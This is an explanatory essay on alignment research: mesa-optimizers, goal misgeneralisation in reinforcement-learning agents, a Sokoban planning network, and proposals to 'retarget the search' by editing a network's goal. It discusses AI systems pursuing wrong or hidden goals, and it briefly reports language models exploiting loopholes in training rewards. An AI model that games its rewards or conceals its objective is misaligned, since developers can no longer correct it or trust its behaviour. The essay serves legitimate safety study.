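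The comparison also has to hold at a fixed running time. A computer program can repeat a step a thousand times without getting longer, but a network without loops needs separate weights for each layer. In the ring of 20 cells, the spreading signal would need 360 copies of its update. That is still far fewer than the table's 7,600 rows, but the geometric rule needs no repetition. Search would be harder to implement this way in a chess network, because the possible continuations multiply with every move.

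Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training. They also speculatively conjecture that the smallest circuit for a task is never a mesa-optimizer. A circuit has no loops, so each repetition of a step adds to its size. A network without loops is more like a circuit than a Python program in this respect, so a preference for small size could disfavour search.

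The choice of description language also affects the argument, because it determines how compact an algorithm appears. An observer can choose whichever language seems reasonable. In training, the architecture and training method determine what is easy to learn, but nobody can yet write out the description language they imply. The Sokoban network can easily learn a rule that spreads across the board because it shares weights, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn a repeated step again in each layer. Search may therefore be compact for one architecture and not for another, whatever its length in Python.

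Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument from variety, which doesn't depend on program length. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total, that the task has N kinds of situation, and that building a search worth x bits in every situation costs f(x). Training then does best with

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x.

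For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 50x, so that training can produce a search of at most 20 bits. With 10 kinds of situation, training can instead put 100 bits into the response to each, which is better than search. With 100 kinds, it can put only 10 bits into each, so search is better. The two are equal at 50 kinds.

The model assumes that each kind of situation needs a completely different policy, so nothing learned for one helps with another. This assumption puts heuristics at a disadvantage. The rules in the arithmetic models are useful because each one applies to many sums, and a chess rule about undefended pieces applies to many positions. Having more varied situations favours search only to the extent that such rules don't carry over from one situation to another.

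### Optimization by degrees

A later post, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, accepts that networks optimize but expects "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities" instead of a clean search procedure. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation, so the result approximates that of a search even though no search is taking place.

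Like Millidge, the post argues mainly from the limited computation in a forward pass. A network that used each layer for one step of tree search would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for good heuristics. One reader replied that a network can do many things at once, so it might have room for a repeated search process if that process helped with many kinds of tasks.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that networks trained on mazes, chess or small optimization problems will not solve them by repeating one procedure. Later evidence is mixed. The chess network's look-ahead, which competes with a preference for caution, fits the prediction well. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer doesn't, because it looks up one parent after another in successive layers. The Sokoban network also repeats a procedure, but it is recurrent, and according to the post, more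 recurrence would require rethinking its arguments.

If this account is right, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the first step of the mesa-optimizer argument holds. According to the post, the ability to optimize should increase gradually as models improve, without a clear warning sign when it begins. The post's main concern is optimization that lets a model make long-term plans with catastrophic results. By that standard, we would learn little about the risk from finding that a model briefly compares two chess moves.

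### Wrong goals without a claim about search

Goal misgeneralisation describes the danger without mentioning optimizers: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations, including the video-game agent that ignored the coin. Under their formal definition, which adapts Orseau and colleagues' test, an agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward but its behaviour is still better described as pursuing a goal than as reacting to its surroundings. They state that this can happen without mesa-optimization.

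In a further experiment, the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. But the agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. A network can therefore contain a value estimate that does not describe the goal the agent pursues.

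Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were placed.

More recent work suggests that such goals can be quite orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes. Each agent learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross, or two different objects in succession. The researchers then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs that included new shapes and a new colour. They gave each object a score and modelled each choice as

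P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of choosing A. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the pairs held back. The training reward had not required any consistency between such choices.

Early training also had a lasting effect on an agent's preferences. An agent that first learned to pursue a blue ring and later a red cross, for example, tended to keep some preference for features of the ring. Brown and Young measured these preferences entirely from behaviour. A search for the most valuable object could produce them, but so could a rule that attracts the agent more strongly to some shapes than others.

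Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that ordinary training can permit this kind of failure. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum score, so training that accepts any agent within 1% of the best score could stop there. The theorem shows that such an agent meets this training criterion, but not that training will produce one.

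Their remedy is to keep choosing mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, these will be mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The ideal version of the method provably prevents the failure, but the practical versions only reduced it and sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The method also requires that trainers can create situations that reveal the wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them.

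This can be difficult when people supply the rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that all happen to be correct. It may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different labels to code written to fool the engineer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists goal misgeneralisation as a way misalignment can arise. It uses the coin experiment as its example and makes no assumption about search.

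### Does the Sokoban network qualify?

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues claimed that their Sokoban network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. Training by reward alone produced a process that selects among several routes, and changing the routes changes the network's moves. The same group's 2024 experiments add some support. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. A system that only replayed a stored route could not recover this way.

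The network also developed under conditions that Hubinger and colleagues had expected to favour mesa-optimizers. It can store intermediate results between updates, it uses the same weights at every position on the board, and it trained on 900,000 different levels. It is therefore modest evidence for their predictions, but a poor guide to networks trained under other conditions.

A skeptic can object that Taufeeque and colleagues define "mesa-optimizer" more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues do. They describe it as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, whereas Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective. None of the candidates for that objective clearly meets the requirement. The channels that mark targets record where the targets are but don't score outcomes. The activity along the paths helps to select a route but doesn't reflect the penalty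 for each step. The network's estimate of future reward should include that penalty, but like the critic in the coin experiment, it isn't used to choose moves.

In their 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues also did not find a separate goal that they could easily change. By a lenient measure, they altered the network's behaviour in 82.5% of cases by changing the planned direction of a box, but in only 13.2% by changing which target came next. The probe for the next target was also much less accurate, so this is weak evidence that no such goal exists.

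The domain is also narrow, since the options are routes on a small board and all the levels have the same kind of goal. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the differences between the network's values and its training reward as benign. Strategic behaviour would require the network to represent its own training, and no experiment suggests that it does.

The claim is therefore reasonable under the looser definition and doubtful under the original one. The network is good evidence that training can produce a search with crude evaluation, but it is little evidence that such a search will have a dangerous objective and no evidence that it will hide one.

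### What the three views imply about risk

A realist should take the Sokoban result as a reason to look for search in more capable systems, especially recurrent ones. Finding a process that compared long-term plans and had information about the network's training would make strategic behaviour a more serious possibility. Failing to find one would be much less informative, because the process might be encoded in an unfamiliar way or take place in text the system generates. Even a network without search could pursue the wrong goal in a new situation.

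Even if "it has an objective" is only one way of describing a network, that is no reason to dismiss the risk from mesa-optimizers. The description is useful for judging what an agent might do if it predicts which object the agent will pursue in an unfamiliar maze. It is sensible to compare descriptions by how well they predict behaviour in new situations and when someone intervenes on the network. If two descriptions make all the same predictions, the choice between them has no bearing on safety.

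A person who believes that networks run heuristics can reasonably consider strategic deception within a forward pass less likely. If Millidge is right, such a network is also less likely to invent an entirely new plan, because it depends on how far its learned responses generalise. But running only heuristics doesn't make a network safe. The agent that ignored the coin may have had only heuristics, and it still avoided obstacles and enemies on its way to the wrong place. Heuristics can also be very competent, as the chess networks show.

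Trained networks can also learn to exploit their trainers' mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes in four kinds of flawed training task without being told to. This differs from goal misgeneralisation because the exploits earned reward, but neither depends on internal search.

A collection of heuristics may be harder to check than a search. If one objective guides a network's choices, researchers who find it can reason about what it would lead to in a new situation. If the network instead runs thousands of overlapping rules, they may have to test it in that situation. A language model that produces every word by heuristics could still write down several plans, compare them and carry out the one it rated highest.

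## Whether retargeting the search needs a unique search process

A search process might also be easier to correct than a collection of heuristics, because developers could change its goal and leave the rest of the network alone. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He had noticed people outlining complicated plans for making AI safe, then adding that the plans would work better with very good tools for interpreting networks. He thought that developers with such tools could skip the complicated plans.

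His proposal assumes that training produces a general-purpose search inside the system, which will accept many different goals. It also assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds come to use much the same concepts. If that hypothesis is right, the system may already have a concept close to what its developers want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. The developers find that concept and the search process, then rewire the search to make the concept its goal.

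Retargeting the search would remove the inner alignment problem, which is the danger that a trained system's objective differs from the one it was meant to learn. Choosing the right objective would be as hard as before. johnswentworth did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly as it formed during training.

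### What the proposal needs from a network

Three separate premises underlie the worry that a network has no single search process to retarget if several ways of dividing it up are correct.

| Premise | What it claims about the network |
|---|---|
| Unique decomposition | Only one way of dividing it into a goal, a model and a search procedure is correct. |
| Rewritable goal | At least one decomposition has a goal component that someone can rewrite, after which the rest of the network competently pursues the new goal. |
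| No leftovers | No other part of the network still steers towards the old goal. |

The proposal needs a rewritable goal and no leftovers, or at least none strong enough to matter. It doesn't need a unique decomposition.

### Red and blue cells in the ring

Suppose the ring of six cells has a red cell and a blue cell, with the agent in a third cell and a wall on one of the six edges. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 720 situations. A network has learned to step towards red, and its developers now want it to go to blue.

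If the network spreads a signal, they change the source from the red cell to the blue one. The spreading, the check for the wall and the final comparison stay the same, and the network gets all 720 situations right.

If the network looks up its answers in a table, the developers have to correct every entry for which red and blue lie in different directions. The wall turns the ring into a line of six cells, so the directions differ exactly when the agent stands between the two colours. This is true of a third of the situations, or 240 entries. The developers must also work out the right answer for each one themselves.

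The geometric rule is as easy to redirect as the signal, because redirecting it only requires replacing the red cell's number with the blue cell's. The rule doesn't compare candidate steps, so a network can have a rewritable goal without searching.

Even the table can be redirected without changing its entries. If the developers swap the positions of red and blue in the network's input, the old entries lead the agent to blue. The swap gives the network false information about the ring instead of a new goal, and it works only because the new destination is the same kind of thing as the old one.

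Suppose the developers want the agent to go to whichever colour is nearer. In the signal network, they can start a signal from both coloured cells. If a cell that receives two signals keeps the stronger one, the agent will step towards the nearer colour. No fixed swap of inputs would make the table do this, and 84 of its entries would have to change. The geometric rule would need an extra part because it doesn't calculate distance. The signal procedure therefore has an advantage when the new goal is of a new kind.

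### When several descriptions are correct

The four-layer network can be described as four rounds of inference or as 24 detectors. In the first description, the developers change where the signal starts. In the second, they change the colour that the detectors respond to. Under either description, they change the same connections and get the same new behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations also cause less trouble here than they did in extracting a goal. An engineer who wants to send the agent to the blue cell can read the signal as an attraction or its negative as a cost. If she reads it as an attraction, she gives the blue cell an attraction of 1. If she reads its negative as a cost, she gives the cell a cost of −1, which is the same activation. She would go wrong only by combining the goal from one description with the planner from the other.

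Some accurate descriptions contain nothing useful to rewrite. If the planner's output doesn't depend on its reward, changing the reward doesn't change the output. If the reward contains the whole policy, rewriting it means correcting the same 240 answers as in the table. But these descriptions don't prevent anyone from using a better one.

Retargeting the search therefore doesn't fail just because the search process isn't unique. Developers can test whether a small edit makes a network competent at a new goal, and the result doesn't depend on what they call the parts. A goal stored in two places is a more serious problem, because editing only one copy leaves the other intact and may change nothing. That problem remains however the network is described.

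### A shortcut left over from red

Suppose the signal network has also learned a shortcut that overrides its search and steps onto red whenever red is one open step away. While red is the goal, the shortcut is always right, so nobody could detect it from the network's answers.

After the developers move the source of the signal to blue, the shortcut gives the wrong direction in the 120 of 720 situations where red is next to the agent and blue lies the other way. The agent steps onto red, the search directs it back towards blue, and the shortcut returns it to red as soon as it leaves.

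The agent can also get stuck after a correct first step. If red lies on the way to blue, the agent crosses red and is then pulled back, unless blue is the very next cell. Altogether it never reaches blue from 240 of the 720 starting situations, twice as many as a check of first steps would suggest. (This assumes that the search still works while the agent is standing on red.)

The developers have retargeted the search correctly, but the agent still fails a third of the time. Something similar could happen in the chess network, whose bias toward cautious moves sometimes overrides its look-ahead.

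### Who proposes the plans

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, commented on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that he thought the systems we care about were unlikely to run a retargetable search, partly because this is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, which we know little about. He also pointed out that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might examine ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is deciding which plans to consider, so changing how the model chooses among them may not help much.

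Some arithmetic supports Shah's concern. If the plans' scores on the new goal followed a bell curve, the best of ten would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough if the network generated all the plans for a different goal and a typical plan is useless for the new one.

johnswentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing a search that lists complete plans. A* doesn't work that way, and a search can generate heuristics for a new goal by solving easier versions of the problem. Shah answered that he had A* in mind too, and that its heuristics are very specific to the setting and the goal.

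They turned out to be imagining different systems. Shah was thinking of a network that is itself one large search with a single built-in goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a network with heuristics for that goal. johnswentworth was thinking of a system that calls a general search routine repeatedly, often on subproblems that come up while it solves a larger problem. Developers would change only the goal of the outermost call, so the system could still set its own subgoals.

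Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role. So far, the language-model experiments fit his expectation better, because they found separate planning mechanisms for different tasks.

Shah also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the person's brain. johnswentworth thought it was basically possible, because people take on all sorts of tasks at work and figure out how to do them. But he conceded that most people spend most of their time acting on stored answers, and that a person whose search served one fixed target would be very different from a normal human. If AI systems also act mainly on stored answers, retargeting the search would leave most of their behaviour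 unchanged.

### Heuristics that serve one goal

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, used Stockfish to argue that the most efficient systems can't be generally retargetable. Its search would accept a new goal, such as maximising the number of pawns it ever has. But the heuristics that make the search fast estimate whether a move will help win the game, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Someone would have to develop new heuristics, probably through a separate learning process. (As worded, Xu's goal is trivial, since a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. Keeping as many as possible would be a better example.)

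By contrast, johnswentworth claims that a search can keep many of its heuristics when its goal changes. He expects this because the same few constraints, such as time and money, limit most plans in a given environment.

Both are partly right about chess, because a program with a new goal could still use what it knows about legal moves and threatened pieces, but not its estimates of who is winning. It would probably pursue the new goal, but less well. Xu thought the difference could be very large, like the gap between an older machine-learning method and modern neural networks. One commenter replied that if developers could retarget all the important systems, those systems might pursue human values inefficiently but still well enough. Another objected that highly specialised systems wouldn't have the general abilities that make AI most dangerous. Xu answered that even general systems are much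 better at some tasks than others, as people are.

Xu's objection is mainly about competence. An endgame table that the program no longer consults wastes some memory. If the program still consults it, the table keeps supplying winning moves, whatever the new goal requires. Only the second case violates the no-leftovers premise, and it is worse for safety because the system capably pursues the wrong goal.

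### Tools that reveal only part of a network

Shah's other main objection was that retargeting is useless without excellent interpretability tools. He preferred methods such as debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. Even if the debaters could establish only which neurons were active, one could still point out that the other seemed to be thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such limited evidence. johnswentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on this objection and the doubt about search.

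A commenter suggested a use for tools that can find a search and identify its goal but can't rewrite it. Developers could restart training with different settings and check again, perhaps stopping as soon as the search had a stable goal. This would be expensive, but it wouldn't require a precise edit. The decomposition would also matter less, since developers would only need to recognise a bad goal.

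Another commenter pointed out that the proposal also suits systems whose programmers build in a planner and a world model. Developers would look for concepts in the world model and set their values by hand. They would know the main division between planner and world model in advance, although the learned parts could still contain heuristics for an old goal.

These suggestions reduce what the tools must do, but they don't help someone who has found only some of the places where a network stores its goal. Editing only those places could produce a capable system that pursues a mixture of the old goal and the new one. If the developers believed the edit had worked, that might be worse than making no edit.

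### Stating the target

The network may not contain the desired concept in a usable form. johnswentworth thought developers would probably have to express the target in the system's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

*Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a system whose goal should be to keep at least one human alive. If the system has a concept of a human, the target can be described briefly. If it has only the concepts "feathers" and "bipedal", the developers might try "featherless biped", a definition attributed to Plato. A plucked chicken also fits that definition, so they have to exclude chickens, and then any other non-humans that fit. The description gets longer as the system shares fewer concepts with people.

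A concept can also be precise enough for prediction but too vague to be a search target. A network that predicts how people react to its answers might not need to distinguish what they intend from what they will approve of. If its search is then retargeted to a concept that doesn't separate the two, it may find plans that people approve of but never intended. The concept may also change as the network learns more. johnswentworth wanted a system competent enough to keep its target intact through such changes, but greater competence also makes a mistake in the target more dangerous.

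This problem would remain even if everyone agreed on a unique decomposition of the network with nothing left over, because it is about what the goal is rather than whether the process that serves it is search.

### What edits to real agents have changed

Mini and colleagues edited their maze agent's cheese channels, and the results are good evidence that the agent's destination can be rewritten. But the agent still pursued cheese, acting as if it were somewhere else, much like the table with its red and blue inputs swapped. The edits also had less effect far from the agent's usual route, which suggests a leftover tendency to head for the top-right corner.

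The edits in Sokoban changed even less of the goal, because they altered only the route to the same result. The network tended to recover from poor plans that researchers forced on it. This is a sign of robust planning, but it also means that changing a plan doesn't retarget the process that makes plans.

The Sokoban network changes some of its own subgoals. Bush and colleagues describe levels in which it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one box to a different target. Someone who understood this mechanism might be able to control which box goes to which target. The overall goal would still be to get every box onto a target. No edit has made a Sokoban network competently pursue a different result, such as keeping the boxes off the targets.

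The most direct attempt at retargeting used Craftax, an open-ended survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. According to *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), the game seemed likely to encourage long-range reasoning that could serve many goals and subgoals. The agent had about 5 million parameters and trained for a billion steps. The researchers first tried to find a representation of its current goal and overwrite it, with little success. They found partly retargetable reflexes (responses tied to particular goals), but *Searching for Goals*, another account of the project, reports that they found no long-range reasoning that could be retargeted.

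This agrees with the ring example, where the geometric rule could accept a new destination without any search. But it's weak evidence about larger systems, because the agent was small and may never have learned to plan far ahead. The project could also have missed a goal that the agent stored in an unfamiliar form.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) describes an earlier project that left aside which goal to choose and tried to locate the part of an agent that specifies what its search is for. The project used a toy setting, and its author hoped to later locate and edit goals in larger models, including language models. An agent trained on only one goal may have no part that specifies it, because training may have built the goal into every heuristic. An agent trained on two alternating objectives would have to keep track of which one applied, so it should represent its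 current goal somewhere. Success with that kind of agent would show that researchers can find and change a goal representation where one exists, but it would not show that single-goal agents have one.

### Comparing an edited network with a trained one

A fair test of retargeting would compare the edited network with networks trained on the new goal from the start. These should have the same architecture and amount of training, and begin from fresh random weights, since Brown and Young found that agents keep some preference for their earlier goals. If S is a network's score on the new goal, the edit recovers the fraction

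R = (S_edited − S_original) / (S_trained − S_original).

In the ring, the original network already steps towards blue in 480 of the 720 situations, because red and blue often lie in the same direction. The edited network with the leftover shortcut gets 600 right, and one trained on blue would get all 720. R is therefore (600 − 480)/(720 − 480), or one half. Reporting only that the edited network is right 83% of the time would make the edit look much better than it is.

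The researchers should also test a new kind of goal, such as "the nearer colour", because exchanging two inputs can redirect a network that only looks up answers. They also need to count the examples they used to find the edit. If they adjusted many weights using thousands of examples of the new goal, they may simply have retrained the network. They could check this by training an unedited copy on the same examples and seeing whether it does equally well.

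The edited network's mistakes also help explain why the edit fell short. If the network often heads for the old goal, the edit probably left something of that goal in place. If it wanders, its competence may have depended on heuristics for the old goal. A small edit that brings R close to 1 for several kinds of goal would be strong evidence that the network has a rewritable goal, even if people still disagreed about whether the rest of the network was searching.

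Mini and colleagues made a related comparison and found that moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than any of their edits. This comparison measures how completely the edits control the agent's destination, but the agent's goal is the same in both cases.

Behavioural tests alone can still miss a shortcut left over from the old goal if it rarely operates. If it operates in only one situation out of a million, finding it takes about a million random trials. Researchers would do better to look inside the network for parts that still respond to the old goal, and then construct situations in which those parts would work against the new one.
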